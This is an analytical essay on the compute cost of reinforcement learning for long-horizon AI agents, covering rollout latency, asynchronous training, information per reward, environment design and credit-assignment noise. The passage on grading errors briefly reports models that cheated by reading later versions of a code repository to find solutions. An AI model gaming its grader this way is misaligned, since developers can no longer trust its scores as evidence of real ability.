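Small delays add up when an agent makes dozens of tool calls. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL Agent*, cut the average time for a shell command from 0.78 to 0.42 seconds, and their system completed 28% more work per second. Spreading the work evenly between chips mattered more. Without it, GPU utilisation fell from 78% to 42%. (This is presumably the share of time in which the chips had any work at all, which is much easier to raise than the share of peak speed.)

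Moving data can also be slow. Tan and colleagues describe training a model with more than 200 billion weights on 1,024 chips, with contexts of 32,000 tokens. Between generation and training, the system sent almost a terabyte of intermediate data through one central machine. This took more than 20 minutes, over a quarter of the time for each update. They built a system that sends the data directly to the chips that need it. In a smaller test, with one type of data, it was up to 11 times as fast.

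Long rollouts can also delay training. Gao and colleagues used RollArt to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights on more than 3,000 chips. In every update, the longest response was more than five times the average length, and sometimes it was nine times. The slowest update took an hour and a half. The chips reserved for training were idle for up to 62% of an update because too few rollouts had finished. Gao and colleagues estimate that eliminating this wait would have cut training time by 22%.

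One solution is to start more rollouts than necessary and stop the unfinished ones once enough have finished. In another RollArt experiment, this made generation up to 1.62 times as fast. The drawbacks for a developer who wants long-horizon skill under a compute cap are that the stopped rollouts have already used FLOP and are disproportionately the long ones.

### Twelve-hour rollouts and the calendar

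More chips can run more rollouts in parallel, but the second half of a rollout still can't start until the first half has finished. At 100 tokens a second, an agent needs almost three hours to write a million tokens. Faster chips would shorten that time, but they wouldn't help much if the agent spent most of the rollout waiting for tests to run.

Suppose every rollout takes 12 hours, about as long as the longest run in *From Memory to Guide*, and the developer updates the weights only after a full batch has finished. A 90-day training run can then fit at most 180 updates, even if the updates take no time. The 1,000 updates in the worked example would take 500 days. This limit applies even to developers without a compute cap, because more chips would allow more rollouts in each update but not more updates.

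Still, a limit of 180 updates wouldn't rule out useful training. *CompactionRL* reports complete training runs of 180 updates for one model and 100 for another. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to answer science questions, and its average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 in 60 updates. These tasks were much shorter, though, and a 12-hour task may need more updates.

Developers can also avoid this waiting with asynchronous training, in which some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights using finished rollouts. When new weights are ready, the system loads them into the generating chips, sometimes in the middle of a rollout. Cursor trained Composer 2 this way. Gao and colleagues found that overlapping the two stages alone, with training one update behind, made a system 1.52 times as fast as a similar one that waited. RollArt, which also matches different tasks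 to different types of chip, was 2.05 times as fast.

The drawback is that the model learns from attempts by an outdated version of itself. Suppose the old version often failed to check for leap years, and the current version has already learned to check. Training on a batch of failures caused by the old mistake would then help little, and the batch may contain no examples of the current version's mistakes. If the two versions differ too much, the updates can make the model worse.

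The delay a model can tolerate seems to depend on the system. RollArt normally allows a lag of one update and abandons any rollout that falls further behind. Raising the limit to as many as six made updates at most 1.22 times as fast, and even with a lag of two, the model took slightly longer to reach the target score. Chengxi Taylor, co-founder of the long-horizon training company General Reasoning, reports that a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable, according to AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026).

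With that much lag, about eight updates could take place during each rollout:

| Clock time per rollout | Updates in 90 days if each one waits | Updates in 90 days with a lag of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 17,280 |
| 12 hours | 180 | 1,440 |
| 1 week | 12 | about 100 |

So the worked example would fit into 90 days with 12-hour rollouts, if a lag of eight is harmless at that length. To keep this pace with the same number of rollouts per update, the developer would need about 33,000 rollouts in progress at once. As Taylor points out, rollouts that last for weeks would still delay training.

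Asynchronous training can also increase the compute required. After each update, RollArt recalculates the cache for every unfinished rollout, because the old cache came from the old weights. If a rollout spans eight updates, the model reprocesses, on average, half the rollout at each one. This adds about 8NT and doubles the total compute. Summaries reduce this extra compute too, because the model has to reprocess only its current context.

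Taylor suggests another way to avoid the wait, which is to have a critic predict the final result so that the developer can update the model before the rollout ends. This weakens Premise 1, that a useful training signal needs a finished attempt. But the model then learns from a prediction, so any systematic error in the critic carries over into the model.

### Training runs that developers have described

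Most training runs with published details are much smaller than the worked example. At the cheap end, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) limits rollouts to ten turns and 8,192 tokens. A run of about 312 updates used four chips and cost $120 to $140 in rented computing.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a total of 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP for 1,000 updates of a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics and code. By the 8NT estimate, that is enough compute for about 75,000 tokens per update, fewer than in a single average attempt at the *Interlock* tasks. The run took around five hours on one Nvidia H100, so the chip averaged about 13% of its peak speed, which is within Denain and Wu's main range.

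The larger model in *CompactionRL* has 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active. Training it for 100 updates took 23 hours and 1,472 chip-hours. If the chips were similar to H100s and ran at 5% to 20% of peak speed, the run used roughly 3 × 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP. The version of the worked example that needs the least compute would use at least thirty times as much.

Larger developers come closer to the scale of the worked example. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists separate training runs for skills such as search, tool use and office work, with 1,024 to 2,048 rollouts per update and context limits of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. If every rollout reached the highest limit, the largest update would involve about 260 million tokens, compared with 41 million in the worked example's short case and 4.1 billion in its middle case.

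RollArt's production run lasted a week on more than 3,000 chips, with responses of up to 46,000 tokens. If the chips were all H800s running at 5% to 20% of peak speed, the run used about 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is several times the short case and about a tenth of the middle case. Some of the chips may have been slower models, which would lower the estimate.

These runs show that the short case is feasible and that the middle one isn't far beyond current practice. They provide little evidence about 10-million-token rollouts, because none of them used rollouts that long.

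Developers rarely disclose how much of a model's total compute goes to reinforcement learning. Cursor comes closest, reporting that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went to "additional training and RL", which implies between five and six times as much as went into the base model. That figure includes training other than reinforcement learning, so the share for rollouts alone could be much smaller.

The final training run is also only part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23% over slightly later periods. Much of the rest went on experiments, which long rollouts slow down as well. A developer comparing two training methods on 12-hour tasks has to wait at least 12 hours for the first update from either.

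## How much information one score carries

With an outcome reward, a million-token rollout produces one number, often just a 1 or a 0. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concluded that reinforcement learning on long tasks gives a model about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does. If models learned only in proportion to that information, training on long tasks would be too expensive to be practical.

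### Bits per token and bits per rollout

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. A choice among 65,536 equally likely options carries 16 bits. Language models pick each token from a vocabulary of roughly that size, so a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of pretraining text. In practice it learns less, because text is predictable. Ord estimates about 11 bits per token once the model has learned how common each token is, and about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can also use the context.

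As a rough check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 has about 10^12 weights, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and that it was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token. He was surprised that the two figures were so close, and suspects that inefficient learning and inefficient storage happen to cancel out.

A pass-or-fail score carries more information when it is more surprising. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so for a model that passes with probability p, the average score carries:

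H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

At a 50% pass rate, a success and a failure each carry one bit, so the average is one bit, the highest possible for a pass/fail score. At a 1% pass rate, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens only about once in a hundred attempts, and a failure carries about 0.014 bits because it is so likely. The average is 0.08 bits.

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Tokens per bit, for million-token rollouts |
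|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 12.4 million |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 million |
| 30% or 70% | 0.88 | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 1 | 1 million |

Ord points out that the top row could matter for reliability. Many practical uses need an agent that succeeds more than 99% of the time, and an agent close to that rate learns little from each attempt.

DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, a school mathematics competition, so its training offered less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 needed a million output tokens for tasks that take people about an hour and a half, which would lower the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token.

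The million-token case from the previous section had 4.1 million rollouts and used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. All its scores together carry at most 4.1 million bits, or half a megabyte. The same compute is enough to pretrain the same model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which provide about four million times as many bits.

### Why so few bits can change so much

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Some information is also more useful than other information. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, but pretraining also teaches the model less useful details, such as the exact wording of hastily written internet comments. He allows that the whole argument may be much weaker than it first seems.

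*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides good experimental evidence for that last caveat. The researchers froze a model with 7 billion weights and trained only 13 additional numbers, totaling 26 bytes, which adjust the existing weights along fixed random directions. Reinforcement learning on school-level word problems raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Accuracy reached only 83% when they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions.

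The training run had about 90,000 rollouts (7,500 problems with four attempts at each, repeated three times), so the scores could have carried up to 90,000 bits. But 26 bytes can hold only 208 bits. The model needed less than 1 in 400 of the available bits, so the one-bit maximum per score can't have limited its learning.

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to what each training signal carries information about. An imitated solution contains many details, with no indication of which ones matter. In reinforcement learning, the features that lead to success correlate with high scores, and the irrelevant ones average out over many attempts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar argument, and adds that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning. Imitation gets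 a signal from every token of the same text, so the number of bits can't explain the difference.

Reinforcement learning's changes also seem concentrated in a few places. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal, and that the pattern is the same for three training algorithms.

Larger runs don't need much storage either. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that on a set of mathematics problems, training a small add-on of about 3 million numbers worked as well as training all 8 billion of a model's weights. The scores in that run carried at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without an imitation stage, had 5.3 million rollouts, so its scores would fit into less than a megabyte.

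All these experiments started from models that could already do a fair amount of mathematics. Morris and colleagues note that their model may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that models from another family needed more trained parameters to reach the same result. A few bits may be enough to select a skill the model already has, but far too few to build a new one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also acknowledges that reinforcement learning can't teach a model language from scratch, and that developers first use midtraining to bring the model close enough to the desired behaviour.

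Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, practice on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects models trained this way to improve at the tasks developers choose, but with fewer unplanned gains on other tasks than pretraining brought.

If so, a specialised agent would need far fewer rollouts than a general one, which matters for a compute cap. The information argument isn't enough to calculate how many either would need, because nobody has measured how many bits separate a model that can write a good program from one that can manage a software project for a month.

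### Longer rollouts and diminishing returns

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare extra compute for reinforcement learning with extra inference compute, which a trained model uses to answer a question. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

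Combining this with older estimates, Ord calculated that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is about the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The early gains added little to total compute only because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. In his illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

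Ord thought the poor returns were consistent with the small amount of information in each score. The researcher Jacob Hilton replied that this was a subtle mathematical error. If reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same information, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute moves to the right but keeps its slope, so each further tenfold increase in compute still gives the same improvement. The slope flattens only if each FLOP yields less and less information as training goes on.

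Hilton named longer rollouts as one way this could happen. Suppose that after n rollouts the length of the next one is proportional to n^k, and that performance improves with the logarithm of the number of rollouts:

Total compute: C ∝ 1^k + 2^k + … + n^k ≈ n^(k+1) / (k + 1)

Number of rollouts for a given compute: n ∝ C^(1/(k+1))

Performance: log n = log C / (k + 1) + constant

If length stays the same, k is 0 and the slope doesn't change. If length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, k is 1. A run with ten times as many rollouts then ends with rollouts ten times as long, so it takes a hundred times as much compute instead of ten times as much, and the slope is half what it would be at constant length.

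This is close to what happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Ord pointed to a chart in which its responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. (He called the steps "episodes", but by Thinking Machines' figures each one contained 512 rollouts. The exponent is the same either way.)

The difference between moving a curve and flattening it also appears in the formula that *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits to training runs:

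share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A constant inefficiency multiplies C_mid but does not change B. Under the assumptions above, lengthening rollouts with k = 1 halves B. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16 times as much compute when B is 1 and 256 times as much when B is 0.5.

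Ord replied that he had meant the connection loosely, not as a derivation, and agreed that longer rollouts could explain only part of the effect. His figures imply that reinforcement learning needs three times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, while k = 1 accounts for a factor of two. Hilton guessed that the true factor was between 1.5 and 2. He also suggested that part of the flattening came from overfitting, which better data would reduce. He added that developers could keep rollouts short if compute became scarce. Cursor's length penalty is one way to keep them short.

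The slope for an agent is harder to interpret than the slope for AIME. When the benchmark stays the same, longer rollouts only add to the cost of training. Moving from one-hour to ten-hour tasks also adds to the cost, but it trains the agent on harder work, and a score on short mathematics problems won't measure that benefit.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and Ord read the slopes off a few points. In other experiments at much smaller scale, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of the standard one. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost, and that better and more varied tasks have probably steepened the slope since.

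Epoch AI agrees with Ord that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but finds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. If models also come to use fewer tokens on agent tasks, training rollouts for a given task will get cheaper.

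Ord's forecast that gains requiring little compute were nearly over looks wrong so far. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about an hour and a half for o3 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in ten months. But outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning that took, so they can't use it to determine how much performance improves with additional reinforcement learning compute.

### What better environments can change

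The case for compute caps is sometimes put as a claim that long-horizon training will be expensive "whatever the environment quality". Others expect the opposite. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* describes the view that developers have so far used very poor environments, and that performance will jump once they get good ones. (The title suggests that its author has heard this before.)

Mechanize, a company that sells environments, argues for high-quality tasks on cost grounds in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). It estimates that the rollouts for one task cost $480 per training run, assuming 500,000 tokens per rollout, 64 rollouts per task, and Grok 4's price of $15 per million output tokens. The total is $2,400 if the developer reuses the task five times. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if all that compute produces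 a poor signal.

Each rollout in this example costs $7.50, so a bit of information costs at least $7.50. If the model passes only 1% of the time, a bit costs about $93. Mechanize has an interest in the conclusion, and the price of Grok 4 includes xAI's margin, so the compute itself may cost less. Still, reported spending is consistent with the conclusion. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. An environment that copies a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack.

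An environment that grades partial success can provide more information per rollout. If a task has ten tests and the score is the number that pass, the score has 11 possible values and could carry up to 3.5 bits. The real figure would be lower, since tests tend to pass or fail together. Ord notes that a finely graded score could carry 32 bits in theory, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

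A few extra bits per score can determine whether a model learns at all. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trained a small model to sort words into categories. The model's average reward was still about zero after 100,000 attempts when only exact matches earned a score, but it rose from 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5 when answers were graded by how close in meaning they were to a larger model's.

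Environments can also return text. An error message that names the faulty line contains much more than one bit of information, but standard training uses only the score. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) train on the message too. After an attempt fails, the model processes the same attempt again with the error message in its context. Where the message makes a token in the attempt less likely, training lowers that token's probability. On competitive programming problems, this method matched the standard method's final accuracy of 41.2% with a quarter of the rollouts, and went on to reach 48.8%.

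The additional pass takes about 2NT FLOP per rollout, which raises the total from 8NT to about 10NT. With a quarter as many rollouts, the compute for the same accuracy falls by more than two thirds. The tasks were single programs, though, where an error message usually points to the mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that methods of this kind can miss early choices whose consequences appear only later. In a two-step problem, such a method stayed at an average reward of 1/3, while one that took later consequences into account reached 2/5. The same problem arises on a larger scale when an agent picks the wrong database on the first morning of a week-long project.

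Keeping the pass rate near 50% can yield about twelve times as much information per rollout as a pass rate of 1%. Keeping it there requires tasks at many levels of difficulty and a way to choose among them. *DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimated in advance which problems would be most informative, gave those more rollouts, and stopped some rollouts early. With half the tokens, it did better than every comparison method did with the full budget.

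In practice, developers also use tasks with pass rates far from 50%. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and might drop a task once the model passed about 70% of the time. A score at a 70% pass rate carries about six times as many bits as one at 2%, but a success at 2% gives the model an example of something it can't yet do reliably, which is another sign that some bits are more valuable than others.

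Grading errors reduce the information a score carries. If a grader gives the wrong result at random one time in ten, a score at a 50% pass rate carries 0.53 bits instead of 1. Errors that a model can exploit are worse, because averaging over more rollouts doesn't remove them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that found the solution by looking at later versions of the code repository. Such a score may still carry a full bit of information, but about whether the model cheated.

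Making an environment faster saves time and money, but it adds no information and saves no tokens.

| Improvement | Bits per rollout | Tokens per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Grade partial success | Up to a few, instead of at most 1 | Unchanged |
| Move the pass rate from 1% to 50% | From 0.08 to 1 | Unchanged |
| Correct a grader that is wrong one time in ten, at a 50% pass rate | From 0.53 to 1 | Unchanged |
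| Run the environment faster | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A test program that prints only the failures shortens the rollout because the agent has fewer tokens to read. The table leaves out this effect of environment design.

Environment quality has little effect on the compute one rollout uses, but it does affect how many rollouts a developer needs, so "whatever the environment quality" is only partly right. With a 1% pass rate and a grader that is wrong one time in ten, a score carries about 0.025 bits. With a 50% pass rate, a reliable grader and partial credit, it can carry 3 bits, or 120 times as much. If learning were proportional to information, a developer who made all these improvements could use rollouts about a hundred times as long for the same total compute. But the developer could make this gain only once, and any further increase in length would raise the compute in proportion.

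## How noise and rare success raise the number of attempts

A longer task may need more rollouts as well as longer ones. One final score is a noisy guide to which of several hundred actions helped, so the developer has to average over many rollouts. A model that seldom finishes a long task also has few successes to learn from. Extra rollouts reduce the noise fairly well but help much less with rare success, because under the usual method a group of attempts that all fail leaves the weights unchanged.

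### One score for every action

Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no choices in each rollout by tossing a coin, and only one of them determines whether the tests pass. The update should strengthen the right answer to that choice and leave the other nine choices unchanged. But by chance, some answers to the other nine will be more common in the passing rollouts, and the update will strengthen those too.

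If the developer runs n rollouts, the accidental push on each irrelevant choice is typically 1/√n as large as the useful push. The accidental pushes add up, because all the choices depend on the same weights. With h choices in a rollout:

(total accidental push / useful push)² ≈ (h − 1) / n

The two are equal at n = 9 for ten choices and at n = 99 for a hundred. A horizon ten times as long therefore needs about ten times as many rollouts, each ten times as long, so compute rises roughly a hundredfold.

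A real update has a similar form:

update ∝ (R − b) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_h)

R is the final reward, b is a baseline such as the group average, and s_t is the change to the weights that would make action t more likely. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the sum to a random walk, which strays further from its starting point with every step. The final reward multiplies every term. They report that models often learn well for hundreds of updates before the noise produces one enormous update and performance collapses.

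Li and colleagues propose a better baseline than the group average, which treats all rollouts as equally informative. They give each position in a rollout its own baseline, a weighted average of the group's rewards in which the rollouts that have accumulated the most noise up to that point count the most. They estimate the noise from probabilities the model has already calculated, so the estimate needs no extra backward pass. A token the model was almost certain to write adds almost nothing to the estimate. On reasoning problems with and without tools, this method with groups of four rollouts matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. So some of the compute that long horizons seem to require is due to a crude algorithm, at least on tasks of that length.

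Estimates of how fast the noise grows warrant caution. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) calculates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. But Zhang later rejects any universal multiplier based on the horizon alone. The noise also depends on the baseline, which rollouts the model produces, and how the effects of different actions on the weights are correlated.

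The factor of 100 is less convincing than the denial, because it assumes that every turn adds the same amount of independent noise, as coin tosses do. Real agents spend many turns on routine actions that they would take in almost any rollout, and those turns add little noise. Zhang describes an experiment called CARL, which trained the model only on the actions it was least certain about. CARL matched ordinary training with 72% fewer gradient updates, although it would not by itself reduce the number of rollouts.

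Agents can also learn bad habits from noise. In another experiment in Zhang's survey, agents that received only a final score fell into an "echo trap", repeating safe actions such as the same tool call with the same inputs. Zhang treats this as a failure observed in one study, not as evidence for a general law.

### Handwritten digits with an artificial horizon

Jacob Hilton had studied this kind of noise before the exchange with Ord. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) used a task in which only the horizon changed. The agent sees a random handwritten digit, labels it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then it sees another random digit.

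Nothing about this task is long. The researchers lengthened it artificially by changing how the algorithm assigns credit. Each label got credit for its own reward plus a share of every later reward. The share shrank by a factor of γ with each further digit, where:

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

At h = 1, γ is zero and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, the highest value tested, γ is about 0.992, and a reward that arrives a hundred digits later still counts for almost half its value. Because the digits are independent, later rewards carry no information about whether an earlier label was right, so they add only noise to its credit. The researchers could set the amount of noise exactly by choosing h.

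If a single reward has variance V, the later rewards add this much variance to the credit for each label:

V × (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = V × γ² / (1 − γ²) = (V/4) × (h + 1/h − 2)

An update contains one number for each weight, so a covariance matrix describes its noise. For this task, the matrix is approximately:

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise that remains even with perfect credit assignment, such as the noise from which digits happened to come up. Π is the noise from crediting a label for unrelated rewards. Neither depends on h. The bracket is 0 at h = 1, about 8 at h = 10 and about 254 at h = 256, so for all but the shortest horizons the noise is a constant plus a term proportional to h.

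Doubling the variance of an update makes it as unreliable as an update from half as many samples. A developer can compensate exactly by doubling the number of samples, so:

samples needed ≈ a + b × h

The values of a and b depend on the size of the model and the performance the developer wants.

To test this prediction, Hilton and colleagues trained image networks with roughly 60,000 to 32 million weights and counted how many labels each needed to reach 99% accuracy. The number of labels increased almost linearly with h. The fit was worse for larger models and for short horizons, where the number of labels sometimes fell as h rose. They suspect poorly tuned settings caused this.

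They also found that the horizon mostly changes the coefficient of the scaling law and not its exponent. The law gives the best model size N for a compute budget C:

N = k × C^e

If a longer horizon changes only k, it multiplies the compute by the same factor for models of every size. If it also lowered e, that factor would grow with model size, and estimates based on small experiments would be far too low for the compute a frontier model needs.

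The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the straight-line result. The fitted exponent fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256. Taken literally, this means a model ten times as large needs about 18 times as much compute at the short horizon and 34 times at the long one. Hilton and colleagues think the true exponent at long horizons is probably higher, because their larger models had not trained for long enough at those horizons.

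### When doubling the horizon barely matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task has a constant a of 1 million steps and that b is 1,000 steps per unit of horizon.

| Horizon (h) | Steps needed | Increase if h doubles | Rollouts, if each has h steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 million | 1% | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 50% | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 101 million | 99% | 1,010 |

At a horizon of 10, almost all the training compute goes to learning the task itself, so doubling the horizon hardly changes the total. At 100,000, almost all of it goes to overcoming noise from credit assignment, so doubling the horizon doubles the total. Cotra's formula includes only the part that grows in proportion to the horizon, so it exaggerates the effect of lengthening a short one. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the constant part, which doesn't depend on the horizon, is negligible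 for any realistic task.

The last column shows that training can need more steps without needing more rollouts. A rollout of h digits contains h separate lessons in recognising digits, so the number of rollouts needed falls as they get longer, then levels off at 1,000. The compute therefore rises at most in proportion to the horizon. In the coin-tossing example, a longer rollout adds noise but still contains only one useful lesson, so the number of rollouts needed rises too. Real tasks probably lie in between. In a day of programming, an agent can practise debugging dozens of times but perhaps chooses a database only once.

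Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on Dota 2, a strategy game. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits at h = 1 to use compute efficiently, though the exponents were similar. A longer horizon is a plausible reason, but the game differs from labelling digits in many other ways.

The digit experiment measures little beyond how much noisy credit raises the number of attempts. A wrong label never affects the next digit, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong file may ruin everything it does afterwards. The networks also don't have to explore, since a random guess is right one time in ten and the reward comes at once. They were tiny and started from scratch, while developers train agents from pretrained language models. Above all, the experiment leaves out rare success, which can raise the number of attempts far more than noise does.

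### Success that compounds

If a single mistake fails the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes an h-step task with probability p^h. The table below assumes that p is 0.95 and that each step takes 5,000 tokens.

| Steps (h) | Chance of full success | Attempts per success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 | 84,000 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 13 | 3.2 million |
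| 200 | 0.0035% | 28,500 | 29 billion |

From the first row to the last, rollouts become 20 times as long, but a success takes about 340,000 times as many tokens. The hypothetical developer from the section on costs ran 4,096 million-token rollouts for each update. On 200-step tasks with these odds, the developer would get about one success every seven updates, or only about 140 in the entire run. In almost every group of 16, all the attempts would fail, and the algorithm would drop the group.

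*KLong* (2026) reports sparse rewards, high variance and unstable credit assignment on extremely long tasks. It adds that a single attempt can take more than 12 hours, which makes reinforcement learning on the complete task infeasible. It therefore starts training with short time limits and extends them in stages. In some settings, this kind of curriculum provably avoids the exponential number of attempts.

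The chance of success is very sensitive to p. At 200 steps, raising p from 95% to 99% increases it from one in 28,500 to about 13%, and at 99.65% the model succeeds half the time. The lowest pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted was roughly 2%. A model that is 95% reliable at each step stays above that on tasks of up to 76 steps, and one that is 98% reliable does so on tasks of up to about 190 steps. The exponential growth in attempts is therefore mainly a problem for developers who try long tasks before their model is dependable on short ones.

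Real agents also succeed more often than p^h predicts because many mistakes aren't fatal. If an agent notices and repairs four out of five errors, a 95% success rate per step effectively becomes 99%. Repairs take extra steps, however, so a model can avoid a low success rate and still use more tokens because of its mistakes. In the runs that Wang and colleagues describe, for example, repeated failures quadrupled the number of operations.

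Not every action puts the task at risk, either. Zhang argues that a few decisive choices, such as which debugging strategy to try, account for much of the difference between success and failure. If only ten of the 200 steps can ruin the task, and each of those goes right 95% of the time, the chance of success is 60%, the same as for a ten-step task. For this calculation, h should count only the steps that can cause failure, which may be far fewer than the agent's tool calls.

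Noise and rarity are partly linked. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) says that the same action can lead to different final results in different rollouts, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the horizon. The variance of a pass-or-fail score can never exceed 0.25, but the score's standard deviation can grow exponentially relative to its average. In the table, the standard deviation is 0.8 times the average at 10 steps and about 170 times the average at 200.

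### A test with Sudoku

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, tested language-model agents on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. An agent could fill at most one cell per turn and received a reward only if it solved the whole puzzle, so the number of empty cells set the minimum horizon. They trained a 4-billion-weight model in three ways:

- GRPO, the standard method of comparing rollouts within a group.
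- PPO, which uses a critic to predict the final reward.
- Evolution strategies, which make small random changes to all the weights, run the agent with each changed version, and move the weights towards the changes that scored best.

| | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| After GRPO (better of two runs) | 85% | 68% | 41% |
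| After PPO | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| After evolution strategies | 90% | 63% | 53% |
| Compute for GRPO | 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 10.9 × 10^18 FLOP |

The first row fits the compounding model, p^h, fairly well. If each cell were an independent step, the untrained model's success rate per cell would be 91%, 89% and 86%. Overall success falls slightly faster than p^h predicts, probably because a puzzle with more empty cells gives fewer clues, which makes each step harder. The same may happen on longer real tasks if their individual steps are also harder.

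Tripling the number of empty cells raised the compute for GRPO by a factor of 3.4, but the model finished with a much lower success rate on the longer puzzles. Reaching 85% on them would presumably have taken more compute, if it was possible at all. During GRPO training on puzzles with 15 empty cells, agents usually ran until they hit the limit of 45 turns, three times as many as a perfect solution takes. Failed rollouts, which are most common early in training, can therefore also be the ones that use the most compute.

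Zheng and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to noise. They find that the variance of an ordinary update grows almost in proportion to the number of actions if the final reward depends only weakly on any one action and the actions' effects on the update are roughly uncorrelated. The coin-tossing example satisfies both conditions. Evolution strategies assign the score to one random change in the weights, which stays the same throughout the rollout, so their update does not sum over actions. PPO failed on the longest puzzles because its critic never learned to predict the reward.

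This evidence is only suggestive, because the test used 32 evaluation puzzles for each length, and the gap between 41% and 53% amounts to four puzzles. Evolution strategies are also noisy. In a simpler version with eight random changes per update, the model finished at 3% on the longest puzzles, below where it started, compared with 23% when the researchers used sixteen. Still, the results support the argument that the penalty for a long horizon depends partly on the algorithm.

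### Theories in which the horizon hardly matters

In *Open Problem*, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) noted that long horizons seem very hard in practice, but the best mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning depended on the horizon only superficially. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could prove that longer horizons need more samples without those assumptions.

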